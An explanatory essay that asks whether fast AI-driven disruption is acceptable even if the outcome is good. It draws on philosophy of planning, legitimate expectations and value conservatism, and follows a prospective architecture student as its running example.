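# Is social and cultural disruption from AI acceptable? Predictable change and people's ability to plan their lives

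## What the question is, and why AI raises it now

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing how people work, learn and make things, and some of the companies that build it expect it to speed up its own development. Much of the public argument about AI is about accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI systems. But even if none of these happens, fast change can upset the plans people make years ahead, expecting the world to stay roughly recognisable. This can happen even when the change makes nearly everyone richer in the end. Philosophers, economists and technologists disagree about whether such disruption is acceptable, and on what terms.

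In December 2026, an 18-year-old in Britain who wants to become an architect is close to the deadline for applying to university. UCAS, the service that handles applications to British universities, says in *Dates and deadlines for uni applications* that most forms must arrive by 13 January 2027 to be sure of consideration. Higginbotham's *How to become an architect* says that training typically takes five years of study and two of practical experience, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 and has no delays will qualify in 2034. An architectural assistant with a first degree starts on £24,500 to £28,000 and a qualified architect earns £36,000 to £50,000, so most of the reward for the training comes after it ends. The applicant therefore has to guess by mid-January what work architects will do in the 2030s and for some decades after that.

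A long-term plan is one that takes years to carry out, such as entering a profession, buying a home, raising a family or saving for a pension. Disruption is change that stops people's skills, roles, institutions or customs from working as they did, whether or not the result is better. New software that makes the applicant's hard-won drawing skills useless is disruptive, even if buildings become cheaper and nicer to live in.

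Some predictable changes leave people's plans intact because people can prepare for them. A change is predictable, however large, if people can foresee its kind and rough timing well enough to act on it. For example, *Becoming an architect*, from the profession's membership body, RIBA, explains that the regulator confirmed changes to architectural education in 2023, and directs readers to published answers about them. An applicant can read those answers before choosing a course, but cannot look up how AI will have changed an architect's job by 2034.

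### Size, pace and notice

People who complain that the world is changing too fast tend to conflate the size of a change (how different things are in the end), its pace (how much changes per year) and the notice people get (how far ahead they are told of it or could reasonably foresee it). In some historical cases, only one of these was the problem.

Over the twentieth century, farming went from a major source of American jobs to a minor one, but the change was gradual. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) puts agriculture's share of the workforce at 41% in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. Between any two of those dates, the share fell by less than one percentage point a year on average.

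At that pace, a trade can shrink because fewer new workers join it. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, found that nearly half of the global decline in farm employment came from new generations entering other work. This share varied a good deal between countries. Their summary for the economics site VoxEU, which draws on data for men in 52 countries, reports that most of Brazil's shift came from men who left farming during their working lives, while in Indonesia hardly any did and young men took other work instead. Slow change therefore spared many, but far from all, of the people who had already built a life on farming.

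On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in ten minutes. Every vehicle on the road had to stop at 04:50, cross over, and wait until 05:00 to drive on. The change was fast, but people kept their cars, jobs and homes and had only one habit to relearn. They also had plenty of notice, because parliament had approved the switch in May 1963 and the authorities ran a four-year education programme that put the campaign's logo on milk cartons and underwear. Swedes had not wanted the change, and 83% voted against it in a 1955 referendum, but they were ready for it when it came. There were 157 minor accidents that day. Accident rates fell for a while and returned to their previous level by 1969.

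British women born in the 1950s faced a slow, limited change to their pensions, but many learned of it late. The Pensions Act 1995 gave fifteen years' notice that women's State Pension age would rise from 60 to 65, in steps over ten years from April 2010. However, the Department for Work and Pensions sent personal letters only between 2009 and 2013, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against public bodies, found that poor decisions had delayed the letters by 28 months. The ombudsman found no direct financial loss, but according to its report, *DWP failed to adequately communicate changes to Women's State Pension age*, some women lost the chance to make informed decisions about their finances, and the department's handling "diminished their sense of personal autonomy and financial control".

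The UK government's *Government response to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's investigation*, updated in June 2026, accepts that there was a delay but disputes that it did much harm. The government argues that only one person in four recalls and reads an unsolicited letter, and that 90% of these women knew by 2006 that the pension age was changing. But the 90% includes women who "may not have known exactly when", and someone deciding whether to stop work at 60 needs to know the date. UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026) records that the campaigners' case was still in court in October 2026.

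The would-be architect has heard many warnings about AI, but they are little help in planning a career. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, leaves open whether the world faces explosive transformation over months or slow shifts over decades. That range is too wide to guide the choice of a degree. If AI remade architecture over forty years, the profession could shrink or change as farming did, largely through what each new generation chose to study. If the same change took four years, it would reach this applicant halfway through training.

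### Suppose it all turns out well

If AI proved unsafe or led to a bad world, that would outweigh every other concern. To find out whether disruption is objectionable in itself, suppose neither happens. The systems work as intended, medicine advances, goods become cheap, and people living in 2060 would not want to go back. The question is whether the disruption along the way would still be objectionable.

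Under this assumption, any remaining objection has to rest on transition costs, which are losses caused by moving from one state of affairs to another rather than by either state itself. Imagine that in 2032 software starts to design buildings better than people can. An architect who retired in 2025 loses little. A child born in 2030 never trains for the job and loses nothing. The applicant is by then five years into a seven-year course, with debts and skills specific to a disappearing occupation. Comparing the world before with the world after can miss this loss entirely, because it falls on people who are partway through the transition.

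Some of the losses people suffer in a transition are not financial. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement that it is natural to feel an ending, "in my case a loss of a principal guiding light", though he also welcomes a dawn across science. The proof was a success, but it still removed an aim that had guided people's work. A proof found with pen and paper would have done the same, but AI may cause more of these aims to disappear within a few years of each other.

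The assumption is artificial in that it treats the outcome as fixed. The speed of change may affect the outcome, because a society makes worse decisions when it is rushed. The best-known attempt to picture very fast change centres on this worry.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) begin *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by listing what the world discovered, built and came to believe between 1925 and 2025, from quantum theory, penicillin, the atomic bomb and the internet to decolonisation, feminism and the spread of fascism. They then imagine all of it happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis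 is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything had sped up equally, history would have run the same course, only faster. The difficulty is that some things cannot speed up. People still think, talk and learn at the old rate, and many institutions keep fixed timetables. The American drug regulator, for instance, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to a world where technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, and they would not have time to do that in such a world.

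They call the forward-looking version the accelerated decade, in which all the technical progress one would expect by 2125 at the usual rate happens within ten years. They think this is likely because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI's share becomes comparable to the human share, research as a whole grows at roughly AI's rate. They expect the acceleration to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of fields that depend on slow or costly experiments, such as drug development.

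At that pace, seven years of training would span seventy years of technical change, about as much as occurred from 1955 to 2025. If the fall in farm employment from 41% to 1.9% were compressed into a decade, it could no longer happen mostly through older farmers retiring and young people choosing other work. If careers last forty years and farmers are spread evenly by age, only a quarter of them would retire in ten years, and roughly seven in ten would have to leave for other work in mid-career. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Inventions can arrive much faster than firms and households adopt them, so employment need not change as fast as technology.

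MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the accelerated path would be hard to steer and that people should prepare. They say explicitly that they are not arguing it would be worse than the ordinary one. Anyone who objects to it on behalf of the trainee architect needs the further premise that people have some claim to be able to keep up.

By December 2026 AI can do much skilled mental work, though unevenly. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including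 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's November figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Genewein and colleagues write that AI has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and has found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them.

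Even if AI gained no new abilities, it would get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they consider conservative. If that holds, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost roughly $15,000 in eight years, about when the applicant qualifies, and just under $1,000 two years after that. They call the result cognitive industrialisation, by analogy with mechanical industrialisation. If abilities keep growing as well, they expect a series of transformations rather than a single large one. That would make planning harder, because someone who has retrained after one upheaval may have to retrain after the next.

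According to the same report, AI may instead turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that societies have absorbed every past upheaval into new institutions. He suggests that AI fits this pattern if labour markets, schools and law adapt to it within years, but probably does not if it overwhelms them within months. The historical point is fair but gives limited comfort, because institutions can survive a change that kills many people, as they did in the Black Death, which is on Makrehchi's list of absorbed upheavals. A school system that adapts "within years" may also do so just after the applicant has left it.

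### Five views, and the facts that divide them

People who accept the assumption that the outcome will be safe and prosperous still disagree about how to get there. Some hold that people are entitled to a future they can plan for, and that those who disrupt it are accountable to them. Others say that established ways of life have a claim to be preserved even when something better could replace them. A third view opposes both, holding that delay does more harm than disruption because people die waiting for cures that faster progress would bring. Gradualists think that even a change worth making can happen too fast, so slowing it can be justified. A fifth view is that the public should decide the pace, whatever it chooses. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, writes that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement in AI must depend partly on "informed democratic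 choices".

Some of the disagreement is about values, which evidence can't settle, but much of it is about facts. The case for gradual change is much weaker if fast economic transitions in the past did no more harm than slow ones. The case for keeping existing ways of life depends in part on what sudden change does to a culture and whether the culture recovers. People who want to press ahead often promise notice, retraining and compensation, but these measures help only if they let people plan again. It also matters how much AI has already disrupted careers and studies, as opposed to how much people fear it will. Proposals to slow AI down, or to put its pace to a vote, can work only if someone is able to control that pace.

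## The view that people are entitled to a future they can plan for

Some philosophers think people in the would-be architect's position have a complaint against the institutions they live under, and that eventually becoming richer does not fully answer it. The complaint concerns planning agency, the ability to make, revise and carry out long-term plans.

### Why plans matter

John Rawls, probably the most influential political philosopher of the late twentieth century, wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a person's good depends on "the most rational long-term plan of life" in reasonably favourable circumstances (quoted in Steinfath, 2023, *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*). He thought people are happy when they are more or less succeeding at that plan, which he expected to be vague about distant years. He also preferred a life that gets better to one that gets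 worse, even if both contain the same total enjoyment, because later activities can draw together the results of earlier ones, as they are supposed to after a long training. Steinfath points out that Rawls's only example of a life plan is the choice of an occupation.

For Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, the value at stake is autonomy. Autonomous people are part authors of their lives, which requires real options and the chance to finish what they start. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall quotes Raz's observation that the longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the less able they are to replace it with another. Even if they could switch, forcing them to would keep them from the life they chose.

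Raz valued stable law for a similar reason. *Planning, Market Dynamism, and the Rule of Law* (Kogelmann 2026) places him among the many theorists who agree with the economist Friedrich Hayek that public, clear and stable laws matter because they let people plan. Someone who opens a shop needs to know that the government will not ban its main product six months later. In *A Pluralist Account of Deference and Legitimate Expectations*, Daly finds the same concern in court judgments. Even the modest demand that governments publish their laws reflects a view of people as "autonomous agents capable of planning their lives".

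Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, sees planning as part of practical reason, the reasoning by which people decide what to do. People have more desires than they can satisfy, and they live among others whose actions they have to fit in with. Plans help them rank their desires, decide which to put off, and coordinate with others. Plans also let people think a decision through when they have time and stick to it later, when they are tired or tempted. But Steinfath notes that even a good planner needs a fairly stable environment, and that too much uncertainty prevents people from planning at all.

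Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had reached a related conclusion by about 1800, starting from the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. In his writings on civil law, he argued that expectation connects people's present lives to their future ones and lets them form a general plan of conduct. People who have relied on the law suffer when it changes, in addition to whatever they lose, so he made security of expectations a chief purpose of law. A person can accept that this suffering matters without accepting Rawls's or Raz's ideal of a good life.

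### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

1. Most people need long-term plans to live well.
2. Long-term plans rest on expectations about what conditions will be like while people carry them out.
3. Institutions encourage some of these expectations.
4. Frustrating an expectation that an institution encouraged is a distinct kind of harm.
5. Those who cause this harm owe the people affected prevention or compensation.

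Upsetting people's plans does them a distinct harm, because it can leave them worse off than if they had never made those plans. Take two people aged 25 who earn the same low wage. One went straight from school to work. The other spent five years training for a trade that has just vanished. Comparing their wages would not reveal the harm to the second, who gave up five years, and whatever else those years could have held, because of an expectation that turned out false.

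### Which expectations count

*Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* sets out the English legal doctrine that when a public authority promises to act in a certain way, or has regularly done so, it may create a legitimate expectation that it will keep doing so. Courts may then protect a procedure, such as notice or consultation before the authority changes course, or the expected benefit itself. Phillips Letelier (2023) traces this doctrine, along with the ban on retroactive laws, to the idea that a legal system must let individuals plan.

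Philosophers debate which expectations deserve protection regardless of what the courts say. In *Institutions, Automation, and Legitimate Expectations*, Belic (2023) defines an expectation as legitimate if people had good reason to believe it, an institution encouraged it, and its frustration calls for some response. She illustrates the third condition with friends who play a three-player board game every Wednesday. If one of them fails to turn up without telling the others, the others cannot play and are owed at least an explanation.

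Rawls thought that only just institutions could create legitimate expectations. Allen Buchanan objected in 1975 that Rawls's own principles would keep upsetting those expectations. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. New technology keeps creating better ways to help the worst-off, so a society that followed the principle faithfully would have to keep revising its institutions. Buchanan warned that this would cause "gross and frequent" disruption to people's efforts to make and carry out long-term plans. On this argument, people need institutions to be stable as well as just.

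Later philosophers dropped the requirement that the institutions be just. Alexander Brown argued in 2011 and 2012 that imperfect institutions also create legitimate expectations when they make promises, give assurances or keep providing a benefit. There must be some public, objective sign that the claim exists, and a strong feeling of entitlement is not enough. A. John Simmons used the term "rug-pulling" for the wrong an institution commits when it leads people to rely on a rule and then unfairly removes it. Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha argued that compensation for such losses need not hold up reform, because its purpose is to share the burden.

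Juha Räikkä pointed out in 2014 that everyone knows institutions have to change their rules as circumstances change, so people can't reasonably expect any particular rule to last. They can reasonably expect that rules and conditions won't change so often or so abruptly that they can't make long-term plans. This is the expectation of stability. Räikkä worried less about a single disruption than about "constant rug-pulling". An architect who loses a career at 30 can plan another, but someone who has lost three careers by 40 has little reason to start a fourth.

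There is some evidence that people give up in this way, but it is thin. Kogelmann notes that in areas where industry has changed fastest, many people of working age have stopped looking for jobs. They may have stopped because they doubt that a new skill would stay useful any longer than their last one. But nobody has established this, and a shortage of jobs could produce the same pattern.

### Automation and the choice of a profession

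In an article in the *Journal of Ethics*, Belic asks what would happen to the expectation of stability if machines took over human work at a rapidly accelerating pace. Her argument is conditional, since in 2023 she did not yet see a large-scale transformation of work. Some of the forecasts she cites are hard to interpret, such as one that puts the disruption at ten times the speed and 300 times the scale of the First Industrial Revolution, with no obvious way to measure either. But her main claim is about what rapid automation would do to people, and it could be right even if the forecasts are wrong.

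She focuses on the choice of profession because it is the largest long-term plan most people make about work and affects so much else in their lives. States encourage people to make that choice by accrediting degrees, licensing practitioners and, in many countries, guaranteeing freedom of occupation in the constitution. People who change professions normally expect to be able to stay in the new one.

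Rapid automation would first break up the skills that make up a profession. Machines tend to take over tasks one at a time, and workers have to learn new tasks to fill the gaps. Belic cites an estimate that every job will change by at least a quarter within ten years. Economists usually recommend retraining, and she doesn't object to one round of it. An electrician who learns to install solar panels is still following much the same plan, unlike an accountant who becomes a lorry driver and then a shop assistant. But after enough rounds, even the electrician may be doing work that has little to do with the original choice.

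Repeated retraining burdens people in ways that job counts don't measure. It takes time and money, and people have to guess which skills will be in demand, which gets harder as change speeds up. It also leaves them little time to become good at anything. Rawls observed that people enjoy an activity more as they become more proficient at it, and reaching a high standard takes years of practice as well as study. Some workers will not manage to learn a second set of complex skills. Belic cites studies in which people who lost mid-level jobs tended to compete for low-skilled ones, because moving up cost too much. Young people may be even worse off if machines also take over the part-time jobs that help them pay for their studies.

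Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, economists who study education, recommend teaching general skills that people can take from one industry to another. Belic agrees that this would help. However, this depends on schools keeping pace with technology, and Goldin and Katz found that schools were falling behind in the 1990s.

Automation could also reduce the variety of professions. Belic expects many new professions to consist of working alongside intelligent machines. She compares this to Raz's example of a buyer who has no real choice because the hundred houses on offer are identical. This part of the case is weaker, because nurses and architects both spend much of the day at computers and still do very different work. A more serious possibility is that professions stop being long-term pursuits. People would take on whatever tasks machines could not yet do, and move on once machines could do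 them.

Belic says the argument does not depend on the value of paid work, so it would still apply in a rich society where people did not need professions and many were glad to lose them. Even people who live entirely for leisure will want to keep at something long enough for it to count as a plan.

She thinks compensation is adequate only if it lets people plan again. A course that teaches robust skills could do this, but not one that leads only to another course. If the changes are so large that nobody knows what would make up for them, she thinks institutions should try to prevent the harm instead. She discusses taxes on automation and proposes public debate about which professions to automate. Critics say such taxes would slow growth, and she answers that the value of growth should not be taken for granted. This dismisses the objection too quickly, because growth also pays for medicine,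 pensions and retraining. She admits that governments may no longer have the power to do what she asks.

### Good lives without plans

Charles Larmore, another American philosopher, rejects the idea that people should live by a plan for their whole life. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Once in a Lifetime* (2019) sets out his two main objections. The first is that some of the best things in life are surprises, such as falling in love or getting a lucky break, and they are good partly because they overturn people's plans. The second is that people learn what is good for them by living, so a plan made at 18 depends on what an 18-year-old knows. For example, a child who longs to be a neurosurgeon may turn out to be squeamish and have shaky hands.

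Larmore objects to a single plan for a whole life, but he accepts short plans and even fairly long ones. The case against disruption depends only on plans about as long as a degree, a mortgage or a childhood. Steinfath doubts that there is a sharp line between these and a life plan, but agrees that people in modern societies have to plan in order to do well.

Steinfath prefers to base his account of a good life on what he calls ways of being, such as being generous, loving opera or being a good teacher. Some of these would survive any upheaval, since people can be generous whatever happens to the labour market. Others are more vulnerable, because a good teacher needs pupils and it takes years to become one.

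Mintoff (2009) concedes that unplanned lives can go well but thinks it unwise to count on it. His example is an easy-going man who drifts into a job, a marriage and children, all of which happen to suit him. The man is also lucky that his community is stable and free of crime. Stability can matter a great deal even to people who never plan.

Mintoff also answers Larmore's point about how little people know when they plan. People can find out which lives might suit them by looking at the typical lives of those around them. That works only while older people's lives are a fair guide to what younger people will face. If work changed completely every few years, an 18-year-old could learn much less from a 50-year-old architect. So when change is fast, Larmore's point becomes a reason to worry about disruption.

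Kogelmann argues, more radically, that people who value markets should stop treating planning as central to a good life and give that role to creativity, as he thinks John Stuart Mill did in *On Liberty*. Creative people try out new ways of living that others can learn from, and they develop more of their abilities than people who follow custom. Markets reward creative people for doing new things, so an economy that keeps disrupting people's plans can still be good for its members.

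But Mill does not fit this argument well. Kogelmann quotes his remark that people who merely follow custom need no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation", but the full sentence, which Steinfath quotes, is about someone who lets the world "choose his plan of life for him". Mill wanted people to choose their own plans, not to do without them. Many creative projects, such as a novel, a company or a building, also take years. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that most people, including many creative ones, need some plans that last for years, even if nobody needs a plan for a whole life.

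### People have been warned

One objection is that almost everyone has now heard that AI may transform work, so nobody still has good reason to expect stability, and an unreasonable expectation cannot be legitimate. Belic answers that telling people to expect constant change amounts to telling them to give up planning, which they may be unable to do if Bratman is right that planning is part of practical reason. This answer is not enough as it stands, because people's need to expect stability does not make that expectation well founded.

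People can expect something because they think it will happen or because others owe it to them. A landlord who announces that he will ignore the lease changes what his tenant thinks will happen, but the tenant can still demand that he keep to it. If governments have a duty to keep conditions stable enough for planning, warning that they will fail does not release them from it. Whether they have that duty is a separate question.

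The warnings about AI are also too vague to plan around, so they undermine the old expectation and put nothing in its place.

Still, warnings weaken some claims. An architect who qualified in 2010 had good reason to think the training would last a career. Someone who starts training in 2027 has much less reason to think so, and cannot complain in the same way if the job changes. Their complaint has to rest on the broader expectation of stability, which is harder to turn into a specific demand.

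### Nobody made a promise

The legal doctrine of legitimate expectations applies to public authorities, and no AI company told architecture students that their drawing skills would keep their value. Private firms have always been free to ruin their competitors' plans. Carmakers, for example, put drivers of horse-drawn carriages out of work as surely as a new law could have. Kogelmann asks why firms should be free to do this if planning matters as much as defenders of stable law believe.

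He describes two ways innovation can upset a plan already under way. It can make the goal obsolete, as would happen to trainee radiologists if software replaced radiologists. Or it can leave the goal in place but make the means of reaching it less effective. Someone who becomes a lawyer to support a large family, for example, may find that AI has pushed down lawyers' pay.

One answer is that upheavals in markets bring innovation and make people richer, while arbitrary changes in the law usually bring only losses. Kogelmann thinks this explains too little. A state could have clear and stable business law but secret rules on worship and friendship that change every month. Those rules might do little damage to growth, but they would be intolerable. So the reason to protect plans from the law has to go beyond growth. Kogelmann concludes that anyone who finds that reason in the value of planning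 must also accept some restraint on markets. *Creative destruction and the autonomous life* (2025) argues that societies must give up either economic growth or the ideal of autonomy as people usually understand it, because the regulations that might reconcile them fail.

The choice is less stark than that. Markets have upset many people's plans over the past fifty years while leaving most people able to make new ones. Räikkä's distinction explains why someone could accept this and still object to much faster change. When a few trades disappear each year, some people have their plans upset once, but if most trades were remade every few years, nearly everyone's plans would be upset repeatedly. This answer applies only if change really is that fast. If AI spread through architecture as slowly as machines spread through farming, the applicant would have little to complain about on these grounds.

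Belic makes the claim against the state, which is easier to defend than a claim against firms. Universities, regulators and the government that lends students their fees all encourage people to enter professions. But a licence permits someone to practise without assuring them of clients, so it is hard to argue that the state owes architects a market for their work. The state more plausibly owes them what the expectation of stability requires, which is to adjust its rules when conditions change so that people can plan again.

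People lose the same things whether or not anyone made them a promise. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and has no choices left worth making. The man cannot lead a life of his own, even though nobody pushed him in. Wall concludes that interference by other people affects the value of someone's options less than philosophers commonly suppose. A promise still helps to show who should pay for the loss.

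### A stability the poor never had

Complaints about lost careers can sound like they come from the comfortable. Casual labourers, migrant workers and people on short contracts have rarely been able to plan ten years ahead, so one can ask why society should protect for architects what it never provided for cleaners. Steinfath calls planning "both a privilege and a burden". He is not writing about poverty, but the phrase fits it, because people with little money often have to plan constantly around next week's shifts and next month's rent and cannot plan far ahead.

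Yet poor workers have made this complaint themselves. Belic describes a 1786 petition in which woollen workers in Leeds feared that if they learned a new trade, another machine would take that one too. Kogelmann describes how Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because it would take poor knitters' livelihoods and make them beggars. Past societies gave only some people a life they could plan, but that may be a reason to extend it to more people, as it was with literacy.

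The objection does limit what people can claim. Rules that protected existing professions would help their current members, partly at the expense of people who would benefit from cheaper buildings or legal advice. Growth can also make planning easier. A family with savings can recover from a job loss that would ruin a family without them, so a rich society that changes fast might give its poorest members more control over their future than a stable poor one would. Whether it does depends on how widely it shares the gains.

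### From a loss to a claim

Even a serious loss does not automatically give someone a claim against others. Wall considers a man who has organised his life around a family farm that can no longer compete. Farming is what Wall calls a vital option for him, one he must have to go on living the life he chose. He has a real interest in keeping that option, but he has a claim to it only if the interest is weighty enough to justify the burden on everyone else.

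Wall offers no formula for weighing these interests, and doubts that any set of options could be adequate for every member of a modern society. Preserving old ways of living can hinder people who want to try new ones. But he insists that a society that lets the farm fail should admit that it has put the economic interests of the community ahead of the autonomy of some of its members.

When people do have a claim, it may be unclear who has to meet it. If AI made architects' skills worthless, that would result from research at several companies, thousands of firms buying the software and millions of customers choosing cheaper designs. Simmons's image of a pulled rug suggests that someone is pulling it, but here no single person or company would be, and few of those involved would have done anything wrong individually. This is another reason to direct the claim at governments, which can tax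 the gains and spread the cost.

In *The real price of legitimate expectations*, Brown (2018) argues that government agencies should be free to frustrate legitimate expectations for the public good if they pay adequate compensation. This works for a single broken plan, such as a cancelled scheme or a changed pension date, but less well for constant disruption, because people compensated for losing one career still don't know how long the next will last. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the plan. With a guaranteed income, the applicant could buy a home and raise children through several changes of occupation, but might never have the years it takes to become a good architect.

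## The view that existing ways of life should be kept, and the charge that this is a bias

Suppose a government gave every displaced architect a secure income and a new trade that was sure to last. They could plan their lives again, but architecture as people have practised it for centuries would be gone. Some philosophers think there is reason to resist such a loss even when something better would take its place. Others suspect that people who feel this way are just used to how things are.

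### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen spent most of his career arguing for equality, but shortly before he died in 2009 he also defended a kind of conservatism. In *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), he describes it as a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when more valuable ones could replace them. Philosophers call this value conservatism, and people of any political party can hold it.

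Cohen's main argument is that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it contains. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's statue of David. If Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and could break it up to make a statue of Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful, Cohen would still keep David. In his view, someone who happily made the exchange would be treating David as a mere container for beauty, to be replaced by anything that held more.

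People also value things because of a personal connection to them. A bride may keep her wedding dress when she could have a finer one, and Cohen had a favourite pencil eraser. He also thought that people should accept some things as given rather than shape everything to their wishes. He imagined a man who keeps replacing bits of his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene "ghastly".

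None of these reasons is absolute. Pugh and colleagues describe a family whose old dog, Jessie, is slow and arthritic. The family should not swap her for a livelier puppy, but the answer might change if Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain. Even then they would have something to mourn. Cohen did not say how large a gain has to be to justify a loss. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. This omission matters for AI because people who welcome the disruption expect cures for diseases, which are worth far more than a slightly better statue.

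But many of AI's benefits don't require anyone to destroy what they value. Researchers could use AI to find new drugs while schools and architects' offices went on much as before. A value conservative can welcome the drugs and still object to losing a valued practice for a small improvement.

Cohen's cases may not need a special principle. Pugh and colleagues change the story so that Michelangelo makes Eve from leftover material and immediately announces that he could make something even better by destroying her. Destroying Eve seems much less objectionable than destroying David, although both exist and are valuable. Pugh and colleagues conclude that people want to keep David largely because of its history. A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much good they bring about, can accept this by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Eve would then be worth less than David, and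 keeping David would bring about the most good.

This explains many of Cohen's cases, though some people will still feel they have more reason to preserve a historic thing than to create something equally valuable. Either way, an estimate of AI's effects is wrong if it leaves out the value that history has added to the things people would lose.

### Tradition, familiarity and hidden knowledge

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, finds it hard to imagine people who value things yet see no reason to preserve any of them. People die, so they need others to carry on what they care about, and he describes traditions as joint enterprises that do this across many generations. For example, an architect who trains a junior can hope that a way of designing buildings will outlive them both. But writing about immigration in 2007, Scheffler argued that cultures survive by changing,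 so nobody can reasonably ask for theirs to stay fixed.

In his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative*, the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott described conservatism as a disposition to enjoy what one has because it is familiar, without claiming that nothing could be better. He thought this attitude suits some parts of life more than others. It makes sense to keep changing butchers until one gets the meat one likes, but someone who treated friends that way would have misunderstood friendship. Oakeshott held that innovation brings a sure loss and only a possible gain, so whoever proposes it has to show that it is worthwhile. He preferred small, slow changes, with time to look at the results and adjust.

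A different argument comes from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who attacked the French Revolution. Danaher explains in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* that, on this view, existing arrangements can contain knowledge that is spread among many people and hard for any of them to put into words. Replacing those arrangements is therefore risky. For example, junior architects might spend years checking other people's drawings. If software takes over this work and does it better, the firm might discover only ten years later that checking drawings was how its architects had learned to design safe staircases.

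Burke's argument depends on people not knowing what a change will do, whereas Cohen would keep David even if he knew that Eve would be better. So if AI turns out well, Cohen's argument still applies, but Burke's mostly no longer does. In practice nobody can be sure of the outcome, and Burke's worry is a good reason to try changes on a small scale first. It is a weaker reason to keep customs indefinitely, since some survive only because they suit powerful people or because nobody has tried anything else.

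### Who has a reason to keep a brass band

Cohen's critics also ask who has a reason to preserve what, and why. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three possible principles. A hypothetical case helps show how they differ. A brass band has played at a town's weddings and funerals for 120 years, and the council could disband it and spend the money on a slightly better ensemble.

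Nebel calls Cohen's principle existential conservatism. On this view everyone has a reason to keep the band, because it exists and is valuable for its own sake. Nebel thinks the principle is too broad, since people have no reason to preserve a chalk drawing on a pavement for ever. It also has odd results after a loss. If the council replaced the band last month, the new ensemble now exists, so an existential conservative has a reason to keep the ensemble and none to bring back the band. Nebel's own example is Cohen's college, All Souls. If it had just become a Christian rock label and could change back, Cohen would surely want it to, but his principle gives him no reason to want that.

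Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel finds in Scheffler's work, depends on what people actually value. The townspeople value their band, so they have a reason to keep it. They cannot be attached to an ensemble that doesn't exist yet, which explains why the band takes priority. If the council disbands it, they may have a reason to bring it back for as long as they miss it.

However, a visitor who dislikes brass music has no such reason, and Nebel thinks that even the visitor should save the band if it were easy to do. Nebel thinks this would be true even if the townspeople would come to like the new ensemble and end up very slightly better off overall. In that case, concern for their welfare would not explain why the visitor should save the band.

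Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, is that people have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and lasting longer would be good for it. Breaking up the band would be bad for the band, whereas an ensemble that was never created would not exist to be worse off. Everyone, including the visitor, therefore has a reason to favour the band. The proposal gives no reason to save the Nazi Party, which can do well or badly but is not worth caring about.

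It is doubtful, though, whether anything can be good or bad for a band itself, rather than for its players and listeners. Nebel accepts that reasonable people disagree about this. If only people and animals can be better or worse off, object-affecting conservatism gives no reason to preserve any trade, language or custom.

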